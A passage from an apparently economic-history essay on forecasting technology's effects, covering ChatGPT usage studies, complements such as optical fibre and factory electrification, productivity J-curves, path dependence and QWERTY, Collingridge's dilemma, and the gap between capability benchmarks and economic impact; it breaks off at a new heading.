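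OpenAI's *Signals individual data* warns that these figures probably understate business and technical use, because they cover only personal accounts and leave out the coding agent Codex. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the share for technical help may have fallen because programmers moved to other tools. A use can also grow while its share falls. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent of messages in their data, but the total number of messages rose more than fivefold, so people sent over three times as many writing requests as a year earlier.

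The ranking also depends on who draws up the categories. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026, and sorted them into 28 subjects. Health was the most common, the main subject of 10 per cent of conversations. A broader count that included emotional support put health at 22 per cent. Emotional support made up a fifth of that, or about 4 per cent of all conversations. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The studies use different samples and definitions, so nobody can tell from them whether emotional support is becoming more common.

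A large and varied public found many of these applications almost at once, although OpenAI's testers had struggled to think of things to say to a chatbot. Within 24 hours of the release, according to Kahn, people had asked ChatGPT to fix program code, write a recipe and a television script, answer medical questions and do their homework. Releasing a product widely may therefore be a better way to discover its uses than trying to imagine them, provided that people can try it cheaply and the early uses do little harm. Wide release is less helpful for a technology like steam, where each new use needed a new engine.

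Individual users also take time to find out what ChatGPT is good for. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages per user rose over time within every group of people who had joined at the same time. They attribute this both to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities, but they do not measure how much each contributed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first month, though this is weaker evidence because a running total can never fall.

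OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports that people also use ChatGPT for work outside their own occupation, which accounted for 43.5 per cent of messages about occupation-specific work. A shopkeeper who needs help with a contract, for example, can try ChatGPT herself, whereas the airline president needed a chance meeting with a computer salesman. Uses of language models in distant industries may therefore appear sooner than those of the early computer did.

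Usage studies may not show when a new kind of use appears. OpenAI's classifier must choose from about two dozen labels, so it puts an unfamiliar use under the closest label or under "other". A similar study of wireless in 1910, with labels for ships, navies and newspapers, would have counted de Forest's opera broadcast as "other".

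## Complements: why effects wait for other inventions and for reorganised work

A forecaster who knew all of a technology's uses would still not know when any of them would start to matter, because most uses need something besides the technology itself. Computers, for example, could not help airlines find the fastest winds until weather satellites were tracking those winds. Rosenberg argues that an invention's effect often depends on a second invention that may not exist yet, so forecasting the effect of the first requires forecasting the second. The missing complement can also be knowledge. Doctors had scanners that could image the heart and brain well before they had done the research needed to interpret many of the images.

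The more complements a technology needs, the less likely they are all to be ready by a given date. Suppose it needs five, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being ready by then. If the chances are independent, the probability of having all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. In practice the chances are seldom independent, because a promising technology gives people a reason to look for its complements. When the dynamo made electricity cheaper in the 1880s, inventors searched for ways to use it. Factories that made aluminium by electrolysis appeared almost at once, but electric motors took decades to become common. The search made both more likely, but a forecaster could not have learned from it which would come first.

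### The laser and optical fibre

The patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first saw no use for the laser in telephony, and at the time there was no good way to carry its light. Fog and rain block a beam in the open air. In the early 1960s, doctors already used optical fibre, a thin glass thread that guides light, to look inside the body. But the glass absorbed so much light that only about 1 per cent was left after twenty metres.

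In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, engineers at a British telecommunications laboratory, argued that impurities caused most of the loss of light in glass fibre. They calculated that fibre would be useful for telephony if 1 per cent of the light survived a kilometre, and the American glass company Corning made such a fibre in 1970. According to Rosenberg, the best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, the first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million.

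Without usable fibre, the lawyers' forecast was reasonable, but their decision was less so, because applying for a patent costs little and even a small chance of a suitable B would have justified it. From 1966, a forecaster could have done better, because engineers had identified the missing invention and specified how well it had to perform. Some experts overlooked it for much longer. According to Rosenberg, an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss fibre optics at all, although the telephone company AT&T had begun field trials in the mid-1970s.

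Forecasting a technology's effect may also require forecasting its rivals. Communications satellites seemed to have a bright future until fibre-optic cables took much of their expected business in the 1980s. Older technologies can also improve. Engineers found a way to send 24 calls along a pair of wires that had carried one, and such improvements often postponed the introduction of newer systems.

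### How factories adopted the electric motor

The electrification of American factories is the best-documented case of a technology whose effects were delayed until its complements were in place. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the change. In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

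Manufacturers began using electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The main advantage was that the power could come from a river some distance away.

During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, let a manager shut down one department while the others kept working, and typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent.

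The last step was unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts altogether. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Cranes could move overhead where the belts had been, and more light reached the floor. Single-storey buildings with lighter roofs became practical because roofs no longer had to hold up the shafts.

Electric motors helped manufacturers much more by letting them rearrange their factories than by saving fuel, so a forecast based on fuel savings would have been far too low. Fuel for power was about 0.5 to 3 per cent of a manufacturer's costs, so saving a quarter of the coal would have cut total costs by less than 1 per cent. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The typical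 gain may have been smaller, because Crocker was a founder of a company that made electric motors, and satisfied customers were probably the most eager to report their results. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, who was buying motors, said he would have installed them even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

Engineers knew about the main benefit of electric motors about twenty years before it appeared in national statistics. By 1904 most of them expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large machines, and one was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. They were right that unit drive would spread, but they expected it too soon. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still thought that the choice between group drive and unit drive depended on the factory.

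Several complements were missing in 1904. Most machine tools still came with pulleys for a belt, and makers had to redesign them around a motor. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford to do. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission then made central power stations cheaper, and by 1919 factories were buying the power for 57 per cent of their motor capacity. Even then, owners had to learn how to use electricity. The Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free.

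Old factories were another obstacle. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that owners had little reason to replace a plant that still worked (quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Early adopters were often new industries building their first factories. David added that architects and engineers had to work out the details of the new layout for many kinds of factory, and that hardly anyone yet had the experience to do this.

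The table combines Devine's figures for the spread of electric motors with the productivity statistics he reports.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The electric share rose about as much from 1909 to 1919 as from 1919 to 1929. But output per hour grew by only about 1 per cent a year before 1919, and by more than 5 per cent a year in the decade after. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how fast electric motors would spread could not have worked out from that when productivity growth would speed up.

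### Was electricity the cause?

Devine's explanation is that factories had switched from group drive to unit drive. The evidence is indirect, because nobody at the time counted how many factories used each arrangement. He infers the date of the switch from engineers' debates, machine design and the growth of the electricity supply.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries after 1919, which is further evidence that most industries shared the cause. In the 1920s, industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

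However, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think this change and electrification reinforced each other, because breakdowns were expensive in fast, closely linked factories, which made reliable workers more valuable there. If they are right, someone in 1900 forecasting the effects of electricity would have had to foresee a world war and American immigration policy as well as better machine tools.

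Evidence from other countries is mixed. David and Wright found a similar but weaker pattern in Britain, where total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War and 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937. To explain the difference, they suggest that American schools were producing more of the workers that the new factories needed. Ristuccia and Solomou, however, compared five countries and found no general boost to productivity.

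Electricity's effect on productivity may well depend on complements that some countries lacked. But this explanation makes the electricity story hard to refute, because whenever electricity failed to raise productivity, someone could say afterwards that a complement had been missing. The explanation is useful for forecasting only if people name the complement in advance, as the engineers of 1904 did when they called for new machine tools.

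Alexander Field has raised a different doubt by arguing that the 1930s, not the 1920s, were the most technologically progressive decade of the American 20th century, with gains in transport and other industries as well as in factories. On his account, factory productivity did rise in the 1920s, but this was only part of a longer and broader advance.

### Steam's late contribution to growth

Steam took even longer than electricity to raise productivity. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimates how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He counts both the growth in steam engines and railways per worker and the resources saved as steam power became cheaper. For example, a horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, in constant prices. Multiplying the £3.90 saving by the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1907 gives about £38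 million, or 1.8 per cent of national income. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) | Part due to railways |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Steam's largest contribution came about 80 years after Watt's 1769 patent. In 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam. The delay was partly due to the engine itself, because early engines worked at low pressure. Higher pressure required stronger boilers, and high-pressure engines became economical in textile mills only after a new type of boiler was invented in the 1840s. Because the missing complement was a better part for the engine, it is hard to separate the delay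 in improving the engine from the wait for complements.

Crafts leaves out gains that steam brought to the rest of the economy but that don't appear in steam's own costs, such as those from larger factories in growing cities. Such gains accounted for much of electricity's effect. He argues that they were negligible for steam before 1850 and probably larger afterwards, so including them would increase steam's contribution but not make it come earlier.

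### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth had slowed. This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox.

In his 1990 article, David offered electrification as a possible solution. He pointed out that Edison's lamp was about as old in 1900 as Intel's first memory chips and microprocessors were in 1990. In 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power. Anyone who concluded then that electricity did little for productivity would have judged it too early.

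Events soon seemed to confirm David's view. American output per hour grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1974 and 1990 and by 2.4 per cent between 1996 and 2001, according to figures cited by Crafts. But David and Wright warned against using the historical comparison as a forecast. They thought it showed that disappointment with computers was premature, but not that a surge had to follow or when it would come. The later path depended on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made.

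Crafts doubts that there was much of a paradox. Computers, software and telecommunications equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, half the total and more than steam ever contributed in Britain. Some of their lead over steam comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but computers would still be ahead after Crafts's rough correction. He suggests the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers so soon. On this reading, computers were already raising productivity when Solow wrote, but growth from other sources was too weak for anyone to notice an acceleration.

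### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can also be wrong in a predictable way while firms are reorganising. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the standard formula for growth in total factor productivity:

g(A) = g(Y) − s(K) × g(K) − s(N) × g(N)

Here g is a growth rate, Y is output, K is capital, N is labour, and s(K) and s(N) are the shares of output that go to capital and labour. Any growth in output that capital and labour do not account for counts as growth in productivity, A.

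A firm that adopts a new technology also has to redesign its work, train people and build new software. These activities create lasting assets, much like machines, but official statistics miss much of their value. While the firm is building these assets, its measured output is too low because some of its staff are producing things that statisticians do not count. Later, the assets help to produce ordinary goods, and measured productivity is too high because statisticians overlook one of the inputs.

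In an invented example, a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them reorganise the factory instead of making goods. Their work is worth 20 units in total. From the third year, everyone makes goods again, and the new arrangement adds 4 units a year, a 20 per cent return on the investment.

| Year | Goods made | Value of reorganising | Measured productivity | True productivity |
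|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 0 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 each year | 90/100 = 0.90 | (90 + 10)/100 = 1.00 |
| Year 3 onwards | 104 | 0 | 104/100 = 1.04 | 104/(100 + 4) = 1.00 |

The 4 in the last row is the reorganisation's yearly contribution, which counts as an input just as the use of a machine would. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by nearly 16 per cent, although true productivity never changes. On a graph, the dip and the larger rise look roughly like a J. A technology that made the firm more efficient would add a true gain on top of this pattern. After the third year, measured growth is correct again, but the measured level stays too high.

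Because the hidden assets do not appear in company accounts, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate them from stock prices. If firms with an extra dollar of computers tend to be worth several dollars more, the researchers attribute part of the difference to the training, software and reorganisation that came with the computers. They calculate that American productivity was 11.3 per cent higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017. The gap was therefore still widening decades after firms began buying computers. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware did, and the effect of AI was small but growing.

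The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. If share prices rise because of a bubble or because a company has little competition, the calculation can wrongly count the increase as useful hidden assets. This is a particular problem for AI, since share prices partly reflect the expectations that a forecaster wants to check.

Weak early productivity growth is consistent with the J-curve, but a disappointing technology would produce it too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the promise of recent technology may be unfounded. Economists cannot easily distinguish the two explanations using national statistics during the dip, so they have looked for the J-curve inside individual firms.

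In 2025 Kristina McElheran and colleagues reported, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, that American manufacturers that adopted AI for industrial uses at first became less productive and less profitable. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, some of which had abandoned established ways of managing production. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others. This comparison may overstate the benefits of AI, because firms for which it went badly may have closed and dropped out of the data. The data also predate ChatGPT, and the findings may not apply to chatbots, which may require less reorganisation than a camera that checks parts on a production line.

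### Are the lags getting shorter?

New technologies seem to reach people sooner than they used to. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Countries that adopt a technology late can also copy a working system. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and according to David and Wright, its factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s.

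The wait for productivity gains also looks shorter for each major technology, but its length depends on when the count begins.

| Technology | Gains become clear | Usual starting point and lag | Earlier starting point and lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | about 1850 | Watt's patent, 1769: 80 years | Newcomen's engine, 1712: 140 years |
| Electricity in the United States | about 1920 | Edison's power station, 1882: 40 years | Faraday's discovery of induction, 1831: 90 years |
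| Computers in the United States | about 1995 | Intel's microprocessor, 1971: 25 years | First commercial computers, 1951: 45 years |

With either set of dates, the lag is shorter for each successive technology. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and economists chose the usual starting points after they knew which inventions had mattered. Someone in 1951 could not have known that economists would measure the lag for computers from a date twenty years later.

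Individuals have taken up generative AI unusually fast. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. About half that share had used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic. Firms have been slower, judging by the Census Bureau's figure of 17 per cent. Some economists expect AI's effects to arrive as slowly as those of earlier technologies.

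The wait may be shorter this time, because a firm can start using a chatbot without a new building or electricity supply, and AI can write some of the software that connects it to the firm's other systems. But people still have to agree on who does what and who is responsible for mistakes. Rosenberg suspected that slow organisational change was a large part of why computers took so long to raise productivity.

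Adoption surveys are a poor measure of how far this reorganisation has gone. If a survey in 1900 had asked factories only whether they used electric motors, a mill with one motor turning its old shafts would have counted the same as a factory with a motor on every machine. Similarly, a firm whose staff use a chatbot to write the same reports as before can answer yes to the Census Bureau's question, and so can a firm that has redesigned its work around AI.

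## Path dependence: when the outcome is not yet settled

A forecaster may not know an outcome that is already fixed, or the outcome may still be open, as it is for a honeybee larva that could become a queen or a worker. Much of a new technology's future is still open because it depends on choices people have not made yet.

A process is path dependent if its end result depends on early events, including accidental ones. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side gets ahead by chance, joining it becomes safer, and soon everyone does. A visitor on the first day could predict that all the traffic would end up on one side, but not which. Studying the cars would not help,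 because the outcome might depend on an accident such as a dog running into the road.

Arthur adds that someone with complete knowledge of the world, including the dog, could have predicted the side in advance. In his account, an outcome is open only relative to what an observer can know. The distinction is still useful to forecasters, because studying the technology itself more closely may not reveal the outcome.

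### Two technologies and a line of buyers

Arthur turned this idea into a model, whose best-known version appeared in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for many buyers, who choose one after another in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers, for instance because its makers learn to improve it, an effect economists call increasing returns.

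In an invented example, buyers get 10 units of value from the technology they prefer and 6 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier purchase of the one they choose. At first everyone buys what they prefer, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. People who prefer B will switch to A when

(purchases of A) − (purchases of B) > (10 − 6)/0.1 = 40.

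Once either A or B gets more than 40 purchases ahead, everybody buys it from then on, so its lead can only grow and the market is locked in. This happens after about 1,700 purchases on average.

An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, and could calculate that each had an even chance of doing so. The observer could not predict which one would win, because that depends on the order in which buyers arrive, which the observer does not know. Knight called this kind of situation risk, because the odds are known. Real forecasters are worse off, because they seldom know the payoffs needed to calculate the odds.

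History matters much less when adoption makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. In Arthur's model, buyers then move towards whichever technology has fallen behind, and the market ends up evenly divided regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

With increasing returns, the better technology can lose even when every buyer chooses sensibly and chance plays no part. Suppose that all buyers are alike, that A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 0.01 each time someone buys it, and that B is worth 8 and would gain 0.05. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so every later buyer chooses A too. After 100 purchases A is worth 11, but B would have been worth 13 if people had bought it instead.

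### An urn with one red and one black ball

A simpler model, which the mathematicians George Pólya and Florian Eggenberger introduced in 1923, shows how a forecaster's position changes as a technology spreads. An urn contains one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the colours stand for two technologies, each draw represents a new user who adopts the same technology as a randomly chosen earlier user.

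After two draws the urn holds four balls, of which one, two or three are red. The chance of three red balls is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. The chance of only one is also ⅓, which leaves ⅓ for two. Likewise, after any number of draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski explain in *Non-Linear Urn Processes* (1987) that the share of red balls always eventually settles, but at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

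The best forecast of red's final share is always its current share. If the urn contains k balls of each colour, that forecast is 50 per cent, and its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is

1 / (2√(2k + 1)).

The table applies this formula to an urn whose draws have so far split evenly. The last column shows how much adding ten red balls could still change the outcome.

| Draws so far | Red and black balls | Typical error in the forecast (percentage points) | Expected final share of red if someone adds ten red balls |
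|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 29 | 92% |
| 10 | 6 and 6 | 14 | 73% |
| 100 | 51 and 51 | 5 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 501 and 501 | 2 | 50% |

After ten draws, a forecaster still knows little about where the share will settle. After a hundred, the forecast is fairly good, even though the forecaster has learned nothing more about how urns work, because each new ball now changes the mixture very little. For the same reason, ten extra balls would have transformed the outcome at the start but make almost no difference by the end.

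In this urn both colours survive, whereas in Arthur's model one technology drives out the other. A small change to the urn's rule produces Arthur's result. If each new user looks at three earlier users and chooses the technology that most of them use, a technology with 60 per cent of the market attracts about 65 per cent of newcomers. Leads therefore tend to grow, and one technology eventually takes almost the whole market.

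### Collingridge's dilemma

The table resembles the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

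Collingridge used the car as an example. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), he thought that people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have foreseen the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but too much else depended on the car to change it easily.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than expect better forecasting to solve this problem. For example, plans are easier to change with many small power stations than with a few very large ones, although the small ones may cost more to run. He also described how a forecast can be self-fulfilling. Energy planners who fear shortages assume that demand will be high and build plants to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand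 rises to the forecast level.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of the mistakes it will help correct. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they also could not have estimated the value of being able to reduce it later. This is a serious problem for Collingridge's advice, which was supposed to work without prediction. Croy more modestly advises developing several versions of a technology and making sure that some of them are easy to correct. He also thinks that knowledge arrives gradually, so people can often predict some effects while there is still time to act. An electric car in 1990 was a new product, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

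The historical record is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years and finds that industrial countries have controlled many risks from new technologies quite well. One reason is that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. An engineer can work out what a new engine will emit without knowing who will drive it or where. Even so, control usually came late. Car emissions, for example, were controlled only after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

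This reply works because people can learn about a technology's dangers from laboratory tests or older products, without spreading it any further. With the urn, the only way to learn where the share of red balls will settle is to wait for more draws, which also fix the result. But people can't use tests or older products to learn about effects that appear only once millions of people have rearranged their lives around a technology, as with the suburbs that grew up around the car.

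*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the dilemma is most severe when nobody yet knows how the harm comes about, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a loose collection of capabilities under one name. It lists AI in the last group. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that if AI spreads fast enough, a late intervention may fail even if it is well informed.

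### Rosenberg's advice: open many windows

Rosenberg drew a similar lesson for research policy. Since nobody can tell which findings will matter, he thought governments should avoid committing early to any one large project and should "open many windows" instead. He criticized American energy policymakers after the war for backing nuclear power so single-mindedly that they neglected the alternatives, including ways of using less energy. He did not object to their backing nuclear power in itself, though it later ran into trouble.

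Rosenberg trusted private firms more, because they disagree with one another and so explore many paths at once. They also drop a disappointing project faster than a government laboratory does. Since nobody knows in advance which path will succeed, he regarded these differences of opinion as necessary for progress, even though the duplicated work would look wasteful to someone who did know.

Arthur's model gives a reason to doubt that markets will keep several technologies in competition. His buyers choose the best version available on the day, and none of them has a reason to pay for improving a rival that might be better in twenty years. If returns are increasing, buyers try several technologies at first and then stop exploring. Arthur suggests that a government could pay for some of the neglected exploration, but admits that exploring many unknown technologies is expensive too. If technologies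 improve with use, as Wright's law implies, dividing the buyers among five versions also slows the improvement of each one.

The timing of a subsidy then matters as much as its size. A modest subsidy may decide the result if it comes before the market locks in. After that, a small subsidy for the losing technology achieves nothing, and Arthur warns that one large enough to revive it may drive out the winner instead.

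### Steam, electric and petrol cars

The early car industry looks like a good test of the model, because three technologies competed and one won quickly. In 1900 only about a fifth of the cars made in America ran on petrol, and the rest were steam or electric. Ten years later the overwhelming majority ran on petrol.

Arthur suggested that petrol won because of a small but decisive advantage between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol and produced it in larger numbers. Arthur also cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a modern steam car need not be heavier or more expensive to fuel than an ordinary car. However, his dates are hard to reconcile with the production figures, because in the model a technology wins by getting ahead in adoption, and petrol was still behind in 1900.

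In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) offer a different explanation, using data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. They write in Scientific American (*The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*) that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not after adjusting for performance, and that by the 1910s electric cars could travel about 90 miles on a charge. The main obstacle was finding somewhere to charge them. Most places outside the cities had no electricity, so manufacturers there chose petrol, and they did not switch to electric when the grid later expanded.

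Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a country in which the grid had spread at the same pace but fifteen or twenty years earlier. Bakker (2021) reports in *Infrastructure killed the electric car* that electric cars might have taken 68 to 79 per cent of the market if the grid had come twenty years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen themselves think the most plausible result is a divided market, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

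Nobody can check such a simulation, because it extends the relationship between electricity supply and manufacturers' choices to an imagined country where the grid came earlier. An earlier grid would probably have required cheaper generators or richer customers, which would have changed other things as well. There is stronger evidence of lock-in in the fact that electric cars did not return once the grid had grown. By then petrol cars had benefited from years of improvement, and drivers could find fuel and mechanics almost anywhere. But we would expect the same result if petrol cars were simply better.

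If Taalbi and Nielsen are right, the case supports only half of Arthur's model. The industry did lock in, but the cause was large and visible. Anyone in 1900 could find out which towns had electricity, and could have guessed that power companies would be slow to run wires to farms. A forecaster who thought about charging would have had good reason to expect petrol cars to win in the countryside. The outcome was probably much more open in the cities, where both kinds of car were practical.

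### QWERTY and its critics

The best-known example of path dependence is the keyboard. Christopher Sholes arrived at the QWERTY layout in 1873, after the type bars of his machine jammed with an earlier arrangement. Later typewriters did not have this problem, but they kept the layout. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David attributed this to the spread of touch typing. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. As more people used it, training another typist became cheaper, while retraining an experienced one was expensive.

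David's account implied that the world was stuck with an inferior keyboard. QWERTY is usually compared with the Dvorak layout of 1932, which Arthur describes as reportedly 35 per cent faster. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. The results most favourable to Dvorak came from a poorly documented US Navy trial during the Second World War, in which the layout's inventor seems to have been involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no benefit in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY had survived because it was about as good as its rivals.

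Later work has mostly strengthened their case. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to lock a laboratory market into an inferior product and never succeeded. In a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, since people can change products between rounds far more easily than a typist can learn a new keyboard. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) argues that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient solutions to the technical problems and user needs of their time.

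Anyone with a computer can now change the keyboard layout in a menu, without asking an employer to buy a new machine, yet hardly anyone does. Either the gain from a better layout is small or the effort of relearning is enough to put people off. More generally, according to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, staying with an inferior technology makes sense for each user unless the present value of the future gains from changing exceeds the cost of the change.

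David later replied that his critics had merged the question of whether early events decided an outcome with the question of whether that outcome was a costly mistake. The second requires a difficult comparison with histories that never happened, but only the first matters for forecasting. Forty keys can be arranged in roughly 10⁴⁸ ways. Even if QWERTY is as good as any of them, nobody in 1870 could have predicted it from the needs of typists. Someone who knew how Sholes's type bars moved could have ruled out many layouts, but a great many would have remained.

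The dispute also suggests that lock-in to a newer technology should be strongest where users' skills or equipment have to match and where switching is expensive. Chatbots have one source of increasing returns, because developers can use conversations to improve their models. But a person can try a rival in a minute by typing the same question into it. A firm that has rebuilt its software and procedures around one developer's model would find it much harder to switch.

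### Bounded contingency

Joel Mokyr declined to take sides over QWERTY when he commented on Rosenberg's paper in 1996. He argued that the history of technology shows "bounded contingency", meaning that most of the techniques people use were not inevitable, but not everything was possible either. He compared the process to evolution, in which chance produces new varieties and the environment eliminates most of them. A forecaster of technology therefore has to predict both which inventions will appear and which will survive, and neither is easy. Mokyr noted that 70 per cent of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year.

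In his view, forecasters can often rule things out. Biologists cannot say which insects will evolve next, but they know that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Similarly, nobody in 1900 could be sure which kind of car would dominate in cities, but a forecaster could safely say that electric cars would not cross a country that had nowhere to charge them.

Negative predictions can also be wrong, as when a committee dismissed the aircraft turbine in 1940. They are most reliable when they follow from a physical limit, such as the amount of energy in a kilogram of fuel. They are much less reliable when they depend on the current weight or price of a component, because engineers may make it lighter or cheaper. The prediction about electric cars was of this weaker kind, and it held only until there were enough chargers. Ruling out some outcomes also doesn't establish how likely the remaining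 ones are.

Mokyr adds that patents, courts, schools and regulators all influence which inventions survive, and that they change partly in response to those inventions. He argues that this makes forecasting even harder, because predicting a technology requires predicting the institutions it depends on.

People also organise to stop inventions, which he thought Rosenberg had overlooked. John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, and Barthélemy Thimonnier, who built an early sewing machine, both had to flee after angry neighbours attacked their workshops. Such opposition is often foreseeable, because people who stand to lose from an invention usually know it, but whether it will succeed is much harder to predict. British weavers were using Kay's shuttle widely within a few decades, and in 1812, when workers were smashing newer textile machines, Parliament made the offence punishable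 by death. The sewing machine also spread, but Americans built the industry. To predict how much difference resistance from weavers and tailors would make, a forecaster would have had to know which side the government would take and whether inventors in another country were working on the same machine.

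## From capability to effect: what a snapshot leaves out

Timing a weaver with a flying shuttle would have shown how fast the weaver worked, but not whether John Kay's neighbours were right to fear for their living. The effect on wages also depended on how many weavers adopted the shuttle and how much more cloth people would buy once it was cheaper.

A capability snapshot is a measurement of what a technology can do at one date, such as a model's test score. Several steps separate it from a change in output, wages or jobs:

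1. The technology has to do the work reliably and cheaply enough outside the test.
2. It has to do this for a sizeable share of the economy's tasks.
3. People and firms have to adopt it.
4. Employers have to decide whether to replace workers with it or to assist them.
5. Prices, wages and demand have to adjust.

A snapshot covers at most part of the first step. METR's time horizon, for example, is based on a 50 per cent success rate. How useful a model is at that rate depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and she does it herself whenever the model fails. If checking takes 10 minutes, her average time is 10 + ½ × 60 = 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If checking takes 30 minutes, her average is 60 minutes and she saves nothing, although the model's score is the same.

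### Timing software developers

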